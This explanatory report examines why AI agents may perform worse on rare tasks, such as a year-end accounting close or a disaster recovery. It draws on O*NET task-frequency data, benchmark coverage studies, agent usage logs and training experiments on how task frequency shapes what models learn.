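# Rare and Infrequent Tasks as a Reliability Gap in Deployed AI Agents

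## What counts as a rare task and why it can go unnoticed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, call other programs and work through a series of steps to finish a task. Companies use agents for bookkeeping, customer service, programming and maintaining computer systems. Most of the work in these jobs repeats daily, but a small part comes up once a quarter, once a year or only in an emergency. Developers train, test and monitor agents mostly on the daily work. If agents do worse on the infrequent tasks, the usual measures of reliability may not show it, even though mistakes on many of these tasks are expensive.

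A hypothetical firm has an agent that posts supplier invoices every working day and closes the accounts once a year. Existing products already do much of this work, with people checking it. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that watches a mailbox, reads incoming invoices, identifies each supplier and drafts a purchase invoice. It handles up to 500 invoices a day, and human supervisors review its drafts before anyone posts them. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* lists a month-end closer that runs the closing checklist and prepares journal entries. The hypothetical firm instead lets one agent complete both jobs itself.

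The year-end close carries the balances of accounts such as cash and debts into the new year and moves the year's profit or loss into an account called retained earnings. According to Microsoft's *Year-end close*, a guide to its Dynamics 365 Finance software, a setting on each account determines whether its balance is carried forward or moved to retained earnings. An agent that chose the wrong setting for a new account in March could post invoices to it for nine months without seeing any sign of the mistake in its daily work. Most organisations run the close several times because late adjustments require a rerun, and they can reverse a run that went wrong. A separate option closes the year permanently, after which nobody can reopen its periods or post adjustments to it. Microsoft recommends leaving this option off.

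### Rare tasks, rare conditions and rare failures

A *rare task* makes up a very small share of what people ask an agent to do. Its *task share* is its fraction of all task occurrences in a job or in an agent's logs. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a year and four of them are the quarterly close, the close has a task share of 0.04%. Rare tasks can be scheduled, like the close, or unscheduled, like disaster recovery.

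A *rare condition* is an unusual state of the world around an otherwise common task, such as a blackout when a car has to drive through a junction. It can consist entirely of familiar objects in an unusual combination. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on self-driving cars, compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round.

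A *rare failure* has a low probability on any single run, whether the task is common or rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured this probability by giving a model the same query many times and finding the fraction of outputs that showed an unwanted behaviour. For many queries, the fraction was above zero but below 1%. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a failure can occur in use even if it never appeared in testing.

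An agent that gets the year-end close wrong four times in ten has a frequent failure on a rare task, which is different from a rare failure on a common task, such as entering one invoice in 20,000 twice. Routine volume will eventually expose the duplicate invoices, but someone has to run the close on purpose to learn how often it goes wrong. One clean close last December is weak evidence about the next one. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), agents solved about 78% of benchmark tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. That gap isn't due to how often each task comes up, because the same tasks were available for every attempt.

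How rare a task is and how difficult it is are separate questions. Renewing a domain name happens once a year but takes only a few clicks, while interpreting a badly scanned invoice is hard and may come up every morning. Many infrequent tasks, however, are also long, poorly documented and dependent on unusual permissions, so a lower success rate on annual tasks does not show that rarity caused the failures. To show that, a researcher would have to vary how often a task occurs while holding its difficulty fixed, and few studies of agents do so.

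### Rare compared with what?

A task is rare relative to some distribution, meaning a set of cases and how often each appears. Four distributions matter for an agent: its model's training data, the benchmarks developers test it on, its own logs, and the calendar of the organisation it works for. A task can be common in one and almost absent from another. Koopman defines an edge case for a self-driving car as anything under-represented in its training data, even if people on the street see it every day. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a fact that seldom appears on the general web may be basic knowledge in contract law or materials science.

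Training data comes in more than one form. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict each next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. It gains most of its general knowledge this way, including knowledge of written procedures.

*Reinforcement learning* on tasks usually comes later. The model attempts a task several times, a grader (often an automatic test) scores the attempts, and training makes successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed people across the industry for the research group Epoch AI and found that mathematics and coding tasks came first. Office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was a major area of growth.

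The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as what makes a model an agent, because a model alone cannot sustain a loop of acting and observing the result. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines when checks run, how the agent recovers from errors and when it may stop. A harness can help with a rare task by giving the model the right manual at the right moment, but it can also lack a tool that only an annual task requires, and nobody may notice until that task comes due.

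The year-end close is rare for a firm, but a great deal of public text describes it. Besides its written guide, Microsoft offers a training module, *Close a fiscal year in Dynamics 365 Business Central*, for the program the Payables Agent works in, and accounting textbooks cover the principles. The procedure therefore probably appears many times in the data of a model trained on public text. By contrast, restoring the firm's ordering system after a failed update is rare in all four distributions. The firm's procedure for it may exist only in a single internal document that no model developer has seen and no benchmark includes, and the agent may never have carried it out.

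Even the year-end close depends partly on choices that are private to each firm. Someone has to specify which legal entities to include, which retained-earnings account each one uses, and how to carry over the labels that divide balances by department or cost centre. Microsoft's software stores these choices in a template that the firm reuses each year and may have to update if its organisation has changed. A model with general knowledge of how a close works could still get a particular firm's close wrong. Testing its general accounting knowledge would not reveal the problem, and training it on more public text would probably not fix it.

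### Where a rare task can slip through

Training, testing, daily use and review can each reveal an agent's weakness on a common task, but all four may be less likely to do so when the task is rare.

In pretraining, the amount an item is expected to change the model's weights is proportional to how often it appears. Badhe and colleagues describe the updates from rare facts as sparse, noisy, and easily overwritten by updates from common ones. Their survey covers knowledge rather than the multi-step work of agents, so it is better evidence for this mechanism than for any particular failure rate.

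Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the rarity problem mathematically for driving. In their analysis, only a fraction ρ of the training samples carries useful information about safety. Under a simplifying independence assumption, the variance of the learning signal from all samples is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the uninformative samples' contributions were set to zero. If one sample in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large.

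Reinforcement learning can give a model more practice at a rare task than it would get from naturally occurring examples, because a developer can commission as many year-end closes as it chooses to pay for. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and one founder they interviewed thought that laboratories concentrate on work that is valuable and easy to quantify. Difficulty can also leave a task unlearned, because if every attempt fails, comparing the attempts gives the model nothing to learn from.

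*Testing.* A test set that mirrors daily work will contain few or no rare tasks. A random sample of 200 of the firm's 10,000 annual tasks would usually include none of the ten rarest. Any rare tasks that do appear have little effect on the average score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. An agent that always fails the close can have the same score as one that fails an occasional invoice, although a firm could easily work around the first agent's failures by giving the close to an accountant.

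*Feedback from use.* Developers can learn from what happens after release, and some companies turn user data into new training tasks. The invoice agent produces thousands of results a year, with supervisors correcting drafts as they go, while the annual close produces a handful, all in the same few weeks. By the following year, the firm may have changed the model, the harness or the accounting software. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that such changes can invalidate earlier evidence about reliability. Results from an annual task may therefore be out of date before there are enough of them to be useful.

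Reviewers get less practice at spotting errors in rare tasks. A supervisor who checks invoice drafts every day learns what a wrong one looks like, but the person who checks the year-end close gets that practice only once a year. Perhaps nobody still at the firm has ever carried out the recovery procedure. Badhe and colleagues note that expert review of rare knowledge has a related bottleneck, because it depends on finding people who have that knowledge.

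Rare tasks are not inevitably neglected. Firms often take more care over the close than over any single invoice, with checklists, auditors and extra staff time, and a capable model may handle an unfamiliar task well by following good instructions. Training also prepares models better for the close than for the recovery procedure, because so much has been published about the close. A task that is weak at all four points is more worrying, because people tend to count on one safeguard to catch what another misses.

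### Why the average can mislead

Software engineers call the mix of demands that a system meets in use its *operational profile*. Zhao explains that two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because they ask different things of it. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply the idea to multi-agent systems. They multiply each task class's share of the work by its probability of failure and add up the results. A benchmark average is calculated the same way, but with the mix of tasks its makers happened to choose.

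This gives the chance that the next task fails. It leaves out how much the failure costs. Adding cost gives the expected loss over a year:

Expected loss = Σ (nᵢ × fᵢ × cᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of times task i occurs in the year, fᵢ is the probability that the agent fails at it, cᵢ is the average cost of a failure, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

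| | Tasks a year | Success rate | Expected failures | Cost per failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,990 | 99% | 99.9 | $50 | $4,995 |
| Rare | 10 | 60% | 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 98.96% | 103.9 | | $204,995 |

The agent succeeds on about 98.96% of its tasks. Rare tasks account for fewer than 4% of its failures but nearly 98% of its expected loss. Suppose the firm can afford only one improvement. Raising routine success from 99% to 99.9% lifts the overall rate to 99.86% and saves about $4,500. Raising rare-task success from 60% to 90% lifts the overall rate only to 98.99% but saves $150,000. A team that chose by the overall rate would pick the routine improvement and miss the larger saving.

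The result depends heavily on the cost figures. If a rare failure also cost $50, the ten rare tasks would add only $200 to the year's loss, and the firm could reasonably ignore them. At these success rates, rare tasks account for most of the loss once a rare failure costs more than about 25 times as much as a routine one. Even if the agent succeeded at 99% of both rare and routine tasks, the rare ones would still make up half the expected loss, because each rare failure costs a thousand times as much.

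Engineers have a respectable tradition of caring less about rare faults. Zhao cites Adams's classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years would prevent 0.2. If all failures are equally harmful, the single fault should be fixed first. The order reverses only when a failure from one of the hundred is more than ten times as harmful, so rarity alone is no reason to give a task priority.

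Rabanser and colleagues also multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Expected loss is also an average and has a similar problem. On the invented figures above, a firm with one rare task a year has an expected loss of $20,000 from it, but will lose nothing in most years and $50,000 in the others. After two or three years without a loss, the task may look safe.

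## How often tasks occur in jobs, benchmarks and agent logs

To work out expected loss, a firm needs to know how often each task comes up. It may be able to find this in its own calendar and records, but general figures for AI agents are scarce. The closest evidence comes from a US government survey of how often people do the tasks in their jobs, a comparison of agent benchmarks with the US labour market, and usage data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

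### How often people do each task

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes each job in short task statements, such as "Recruit and hire agricultural workers". O*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. Workers first say whether a task is part of their job. Those who say yes choose one of the seven frequencies in O*NET's *Task Categories*, which run from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more".

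In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) converted these answers into yearly counts for 12,495 tasks. Their standard counts assume a working year of 260 days, or 2,080 hours. They also tried a compressed set, with much smaller gaps between the counts, to check how much their results depended on the conversion.

| Worker's answer | Standard count per year | Compressed count |
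|---|---|---|
| Not part of the job | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly or less | 1 | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 | 2 |
| More than monthly | 24 | 5 |
| More than weekly | 104 | 10 |
| Daily | 260 | 25 |
| Several times daily | 780 | 50 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 | 100 |

Multiplying each count by the proportion of workers who gave that answer, then adding the results, gives the average number of times a year that a worker in the occupation does the task. Dividing that average by the sum of the averages for all the occupation's tasks gives the task share. Farm labour contractors, for example, supervise workers about 471 times a year, out of roughly 1,960 task occurrences, so supervision has a task share of 24%.

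A few workers who do a task very often can greatly raise its average frequency. In an example record from O*NET's *Task Ratings*, based on 61 responses, an estimated 83% of workers do the task daily and 7% do it hourly or more. With the standard counts, the average is about 371 times a year, compared with 260 for a daily task. The 7% contribute 146 of those 371, though the 95% confidence interval for their share of workers runs from below 1% to 40%. By the same arithmetic, a task that nine in ten workers do once a year and the tenth does hourly would average 209 times a year, or about four times a week.

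The lowest answer on the scale, "Yearly or less", covers both a year-end close and a disaster recovery that happens once in ten years. Both count as one occurrence a year, which overstates the frequency of the recovery tenfold.

Bouquet and Sheffi dropped unreliable estimates and matched the survey to census occupations, which left 8,491 tasks in 290 occupations. The median occupation has 19 tasks. On average, an occupation's three largest tasks take about 31% of labour input, whereas any three of 19 equally frequent tasks would take 16%. Work is therefore concentrated, but more than two-thirds of it is outside the top three tasks.

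Much of that remainder is probably regular work. In a job with 2,000 task occurrences a year, the median task, with a share of 2.1%, would occur 42 times, or nearly once a week. A task done once a year would have a share of 0.05%. Some shares in the data fall below 0.1%, but the concentration figures don't show how many.

These shares count occurrences, but labour input also depends on how long each one takes. O*NET does not collect durations, so Bouquet and Sheffi treat every occurrence as equally long. They acknowledge that this may underweight rare tasks that take a long time. Suppose a firm posts 10,000 invoices a year at six minutes each and spends 40 hours on one year-end close. The close makes up 0.01% of the occurrences but nearly 4% of the working time.

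Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by counting each non-routine task as taking twice as long. The original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones, but this fell to 56% when they counted each task as taking five times as long. They also argue that task durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, whereas yearly counts differ by a factor of up to 2,080.

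That defence is reasonable for the shares overall but weak for rare tasks, because the test lengthens tasks that call for judgement, which are not necessarily the rare ones. In the invoice example, the close takes 400 times as long as posting a single invoice.

The compressed counts pose a similar problem. Across all tasks, shares calculated from them agree closely with the standard shares (R² = 0.966). But in a job with one daily task and one annual task, the annual task's share is 0.4% on the standard counts and 3.8% on the compressed ones. The survey is more useful for ranking tasks by frequency than for measuring the smallest shares.

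### Frequency and importance

Workers tend to rate the tasks they do more often as more important. Bouquet and Sheffi report a correlation of 0.47 between task share and importance, which means importance accounts for only about 22% of the variation in task share. The correlation is 0.56 when comparing ranks. Within a single occupation, the correlation could be weaker. Task shares add up to 100% in every occupation, so each task tends to have a larger share in occupations with fewer tasks. If the importance weights are scaled in the same way, that alone would raise the overall correlation.

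O*NET's definition of a core task also leaves out frequency. A task is core if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5, so a task done once a year can qualify.

Importance ratings alone cannot identify the rare tasks that matter. For example, Singulariki's *Develop emergency management plans for recovery decision making and communications*, a page on a third-party site that republishes O*NET data, lists an importance of 4.5 for two tasks of business continuity planners, testing disaster recovery plans and developing them for data centres and similar sites. The page gives no frequencies, and planners may well do both tasks routinely. The rare task is the recovery itself, which may fall to a systems administrator with a different task list.

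Finding important rare tasks requires combining the importance and frequency scales, for example by selecting tasks with an importance of at least 4 that most workers do once a year or less. O*NET publishes both ratings, so a firm could make a first list for its own occupations without running a new survey. It would still have to estimate how much damage a mistake would do, because the importance rating doesn't measure that.

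Even an accurate count of how often a worker does a task may not apply to an agent. An accountant with 40 small clients may close 40 sets of books a year, although each client has only one close. Similarly, the developer of an agent that serves thousands of firms could see thousands of closes, mostly in the same few weeks.

### What agent benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Developers use benchmarks to measure progress and decide what to improve, so they may neither measure nor improve performance on a task that no benchmark includes. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market.

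Wang and colleagues built a list of domains and a list of skills from O*NET. The domain list divides work into 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, and then into occupations and tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill list contains 41 skills, such as getting information. They used a language model, GPT-5, to match each benchmark task to every domain and skill that applied. To limit the cost, they sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new tasks added little coverage, for a total of 10,288 tasks across all benchmarks. In a check of 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed on about 91% of domain matches and 89% of skill matches.

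The benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, mainly programming, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of benchmark examples (roughly 270) and law for 0.3% (roughly 60), even though Wang and colleagues class 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. The benchmark percentages are based on 19,179 examples, which is more than the number of tasks sampled, presumably because a task that belongs to two domains counts in both.

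Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to researchers' preference for work that is easy to specify in writing and easy to check. Some rare tasks meet that description. Benchmarks of accounting and tax work exist, for example, and a program can compare an agent's closing balances with the correct ones. Disaster recovery is harder to turn into a test because the right steps depend on what has broken and on systems that outsiders cannot see.

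Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain list, but this is a coarse measure. Each benchmark's domain figure is a multiple of 1/23, allowing for rounding, so Wang and colleagues probably counted job families. If so, the benchmarks cover 13 of 23 families, and one matching task is enough to cover a family. A benchmark with one routine accounting task would then cover business and financial operations as fully as one that also included a year-end close.

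Wang and colleagues measure domains by employment and pay, and skills by employment, pay and rated importance, but their comparison does not account for how often tasks occur. Their results do not show whether any of the 43 benchmarks labels its tasks by how often people do them. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents for digital work, classifies working conditions by persistence, which is whether an agent's responsibility ends when it delivers a result, and openness, which is how much the agent has to find out for itself. An annual task could fall anywhere on either dimension.

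Researchers could fill part of this gap with existing data. O*NET supplies both the list of work that Wang and colleagues used and the frequency ratings that Bouquet and Sheffi used. Joining them would show what proportion of benchmark tasks correspond to work that most people do once a year or less. The complete benchmarks would be better for this than samples, which can miss unusual tasks. A type of task that appears once among the 16,833 tasks in WorkArena, a benchmark of web-based office work, had less than a 2% chance of entering the sample of 300.

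Benchmarks also leave out some features that many infrequent tasks share. Wang and colleagues found that few benchmark tasks outside computing, business and office work had more than six workflow steps, and that benchmarks in general rarely tested interaction with other people. A year-end close can take days and often involves chasing colleagues for missing documents, so a good score on short, self-contained accounting exercises wouldn't show that an agent can finish the close.

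### What agent logs record

Logs from deployed agents could in principle show how often the agents meet rare tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public programming interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. Other fields, including finance, customer service and sales, each made up no more than a few per cent. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the data, so Claude classified the calls.

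Shares of tool calls don't measure how often tasks occur, because an agent may make hundreds of calls to fix one program but only a handful to renew a domain name. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents work with many steps. A year-end close that took 2,000 calls could look like a major activity in the week it ran and be absent for the rest of the year. Bouquet and Sheffi's shares have the opposite bias, giving too little weight to long tasks.

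Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. The proportion of tasks that include an irreversible call could be much higher. If each call in a 50-call task had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of such tasks would contain at least one. But irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that proportion.

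Irreversible actions also aren't necessarily rare. Agents may email customers all day, though a sent email can't be undone, while a trial restore from a backup is rare and can be repeated. An approval gate makes an agent stop until an authorised person or check lets it continue. If a firm applied the gate only to irreversible actions, it would miss some rare tasks.

Anthropic's results leave out some rare tasks because its method groups similar actions and automatically drops any group with too few calls or too few customers. The year-end close might still appear because so many firms run one, but a recovery procedure that only one company uses would not. One emergency task, responding to fires and giving fire safety information, did appear, with an average risk score of 3.6 out of 10. Anthropic could not tell which of the riskier actions were real and which were simulations or tests.

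The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, a period that includes the calendar year-end but not the US tax deadline in April. Because they span less than a year, they cannot show whether a task recurs annually.

Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This analysis covers a longer period than the earlier one but a narrower range of work. It also averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it provides little evidence of how often any one person's tasks repeat.

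Usage data can also show how closely people supervise agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

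That way of supervising suits software, where people can run the code to see whether it works. It may suit an annual task less well, because reviewers get so little practice at it. Human involvement was also lower on harder work in calls to Anthropic's API. 87% of calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of calls for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

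None of these data measure how often agents fail at rare tasks. Limited testing is a reason to check an agent's work, but the agent may still do it well. Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks cover 85.4% of skills, a much larger share than they cover of domains, so developers may already have tested many of the skills that an untested job requires. Heavy testing doesn't guarantee success either, since success rates in software engineering, which has the most benchmark tasks, still dropped sharply as tasks became more complex. If no benchmark includes a firm's year-end close, the firm can't tell from benchmarks whether an agent would fail at it 1% or 40% of the time.

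## Training experiments on how frequency affects learning

Training experiments can separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty, which surveys and benchmarks cannot do. A researcher trains the same network several times on the same task and changes only how often the task appears in the data. Using experiments of this kind, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) that a small network can fail to learn an infrequent task however long it trains, even if it could learn the task when trained on that task alone.

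### Which features a network learns

Huang's team began with a mixture of simple prediction tasks. Each input is a list of random numbers, and each task has its own rule for calculating an answer from them. A *feature* is a combination of the input numbers that helps predict the answer, and its *strength* is how much of the variation in the answers it accounts for. No two tasks have a feature in common, but all the tasks share one layer of the network, which has room for a fixed number of features, called its *width*.

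Training minimises the average error over the whole mixture. If the shared layer leaves out a feature, the error on that feature's task rises by the feature's strength, and the average error rises by the strength multiplied by the task's frequency. This product is the feature's *utility*:

Utility = task frequency × feature strength

A layer with room for N features therefore does best by keeping the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

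Suppose one task supplies 95% of the examples and another supplies 5%. Each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
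| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task. If the strengths continue in the same pattern, it explains about 87% of the variation in the common task's answers and 82% of the variation overall. With room for a fifth feature, it explains 61% of the variation in the rare task's answers, but the overall figure rises only to 85%.

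A small change in frequency can have the same effect as the extra room. If the rare task supplied 6% of the examples instead of 5%, its first feature would have a utility of 0.060, just enough to displace the common task's fourth feature. The four-feature network would then explain 61% of the rare task instead of none of it.

Utility does not depend on how serious a mistake is. A developer can correct for this by giving errors more weight in training on tasks where mistakes are serious. Doubling the weight on the rare task would raise the utility of its first feature to 0.10 and move that feature to fourth place. But the developer has to know that the task exists and which examples belong to it.

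### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The utility rule describes the best arrangement a network could reach. Huang and colleagues also explain how common tasks displace a rare one during training, through the small weight updates that follow each batch of examples.

Their simplest case has one neuron and two tasks. An update on the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards that task's feature, and every update on the common task turns it back. When the neuron is already close to the common feature, the fraction of its alignment with the rare feature that survives G common updates is about

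(1 − 2η)^G

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 82% of the alignment survives ten common updates, but only 13% survives a hundred.

A wider network can escape this loop because the updates from common tasks weaken as it learns them. The size of these updates is at most 2√(λδ), where δ is the remaining error on the common tasks, weighted by frequency, and λ is the highest utility of any common feature. Cutting the remaining error to a hundredth cuts this limit to a tenth. A wide network has enough room to learn the common tasks almost completely, and their updates then become too weak to erase the rare task before its next example arrives. A narrow network never finishes learning the common tasks, so their updates stay strong.

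The team tested this account by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks. In one set of runs, the rarest task made up about 0.25% of the examples. The utility rule closely predicted the final error on each task, and extra width helped the infrequent tasks most. Even after a million training steps, ten times the usual number, the narrow networks' error on the tasks they had no room for was still close to that of always guessing the average answer.

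The order of learning depended on more than frequency. In one version of the experiment, the most common task needed two features to cover 90% of its variation, while the rarest needed twelve. The networks learned some features of rare tasks before weaker features of more common ones, as the utility rule predicts. By the same rule, a simple, rare task can be learned before a complicated, common one.

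The spacing of rare examples also affected learning. In another experiment, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then put enough examples of it in one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wider networks kept part of it and built on it. Longer gaps hurt learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks.

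Annual tasks could reach a model in much the same way. If a developer trained a model on user data in the order it came in, most year-end closes would arrive within the same few weeks each year. Shuffling the data would spread them out, but the developer would first have to collect a year's worth.

### Language models with an invented task

Language models learn far messier tasks than these, so Huang and colleagues repeated the tests on OLMo, a family of open models. They trained versions with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a network) on up to 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

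Counting how often a natural task appears in that much text is hard, so the researchers invented two tasks and inserted examples at rates they controlled. They gave each of 100 randomly chosen tokens a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a pair of these tokens precedes a label that shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the pair precedes the token whose number equals the last two digits of their sum. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half of them out of training to use as a test. A model could do well on the test pairs only by learning something about the hidden numbering.

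The task frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the lowest is about one example in every ten batches of four million tokens. Only the larger models learned the infrequent tasks, and they also did well on the test pairs. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes improved in much the same way, although the larger ones needed less data. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones kept improving.

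The spacing result also held. Putting 100 examples into every hundredth batch led to higher error than putting one example into every batch, although the total was the same.

To look for interference, the researchers measured how closely each update matched the change that would most improve the comparison task, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction). In the 1-billion-parameter model, the part of the update that came from ordinary text scored almost exactly 0. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons that the task relied on. This measurement covers only the neurons most involved in one task, but the result is consistent with the explanation from the simpler networks.

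### How rare is too rare?

Earlier theories had already linked scale to the *long tail*, the many items that are each rare but together make up a substantial part of a distribution. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that when many kinds of example appear only once or a few times, a model has to memorise individual examples to predict well. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treated a model's abilities as separate units, learned in order of how often they are useful. On this view, larger models improve steadily because they learn units that are useful less and less often. Huang and colleagues add an account of how interference can stop a small model from accumulating what it learns. They also suggest that memorising is a step towards generalising, because a model that retains individual examples for longer has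 more to generalise from.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how rare information can be before a model fails to learn it. They mixed short biographies of 320,000 invented people with ordinary web text and tested whether models trained on the mixture could recall details such as a person's birthplace. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times during training. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only when the share rose above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model trained with four times as many biographies, accuracy jumped from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

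Their explanation resembles the utility rule. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it reduces the average error most. A fact has to appear often enough to be worth more than the next improvement in predicting web text. Gu's team predicted that this threshold frequency would fall as a power of model size:

Threshold frequency ∝ 1 / (model size)^(α + 1)

The exponent α describes how quickly a model's error on web text falls as the model grows. Its measured value was 0.283, which predicts a power of 1.283, and the thresholds in the experiment gave 1.152. At a power of 1.152, a model ten times as large could learn facts that appear about a fourteenth as often.

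The same pattern appeared, less precisely, in the published Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families. Larger models could generally answer questions about more obscure subjects, but the rate of improvement differed between families. Gu's team had to use Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact appeared in training.

Most of this evidence concerns recalling facts, whereas an agent has to carry out procedures. However, Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for one simple procedure, calculating the slope of a line between two points. They note that the parts of a real subject vary in difficulty, so each part may have a different threshold and overall improvement may look gradual.

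One experiment tested whether removing training data could help. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. Training it on about 56% of them, while keeping the total amount of training text the same, raised its accuracy to roughly 40% because each remaining biography appeared more often. With 62.5% of them, accuracy was near zero. If the same holds for procedures, a developer with a limited budget might do better to teach a few rare tasks thoroughly than to include one or two examples of every task.

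Rare tasks may also need fewer examples than these thresholds suggest if they share something with frequent ones. In *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2021) studied how small language models learn which contexts, such as negations and questions, allow words like "any" and "ever". Among nine of these contexts, the less frequent ones needed fewer examples (a correlation of 0.89 between frequency and examples needed), apparently because the models had already learned much of the pattern from other contexts.

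This result is weaker than it looks because the study counted the examples a model needed to reach 95% of its own final accuracy. In the rarest context, simple questions, final accuracy was only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the models had less to learn before they met the target. Sharing of this kind is still plausible in office work. A year-end close uses the same ledger and many of the same journal entries as daily bookkeeping. Steps specific to the close, such as deciding which balances to carry forward, would benefit less.

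In both sets of experiments, larger models could learn a task from less frequent examples, so the most capable current models should learn many tasks that these small models missed. But the experiments don't show how rare a task can be before the most capable models fail to learn it. The largest model that Huang's team trained had about 4 billion parameters, and the team did not test extreme frequencies. Even their rarest setting, one example in every ten batches, adds up to about 5,000 examples over a full run of 50,000 batches, while a firm's private recovery procedure may not appear in the training data at all.

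Developers seldom publish the size or training mixture of their best models, so outsiders can't simply extrapolate the experimental results to those models. Testing finished models on common and rare versions of the same task can show whether they still do worse on the rare version, but the tester usually has to guess how often each version appeared in training.

### Task mixtures in reinforcement learning

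Developers choose the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning, but if it matches how often tasks occur in the world, agents learn the rare ones poorly, as other networks do. In *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) trained agents in simulated worlds where a few objects or tasks appeared very often and most appeared rarely. In one world, an agent had to lift the object named in an instruction. It succeeded on nearly every attempt when objects appeared at their training frequencies, but on only 59% of attempts with the ten rarest of the 50 objects. The room held three objects, so picking at random would succeed a third of the time.

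Another of their experiments varied the frequency of whole tasks. The researchers trained agents on 30 tasks in a 3D world, with some far more common than others, and then reversed the frequencies so that the most common tasks became the rarest. With the original frequencies, an agent scored 55% of human level on the training mixture and 32% on the six rarest tasks. With the frequencies reversed, the scores were 45% and 35%. Since the gap remained after the reversal, differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain all of it. However, scores varied so much between tasks that the size of the effect is uncertain.

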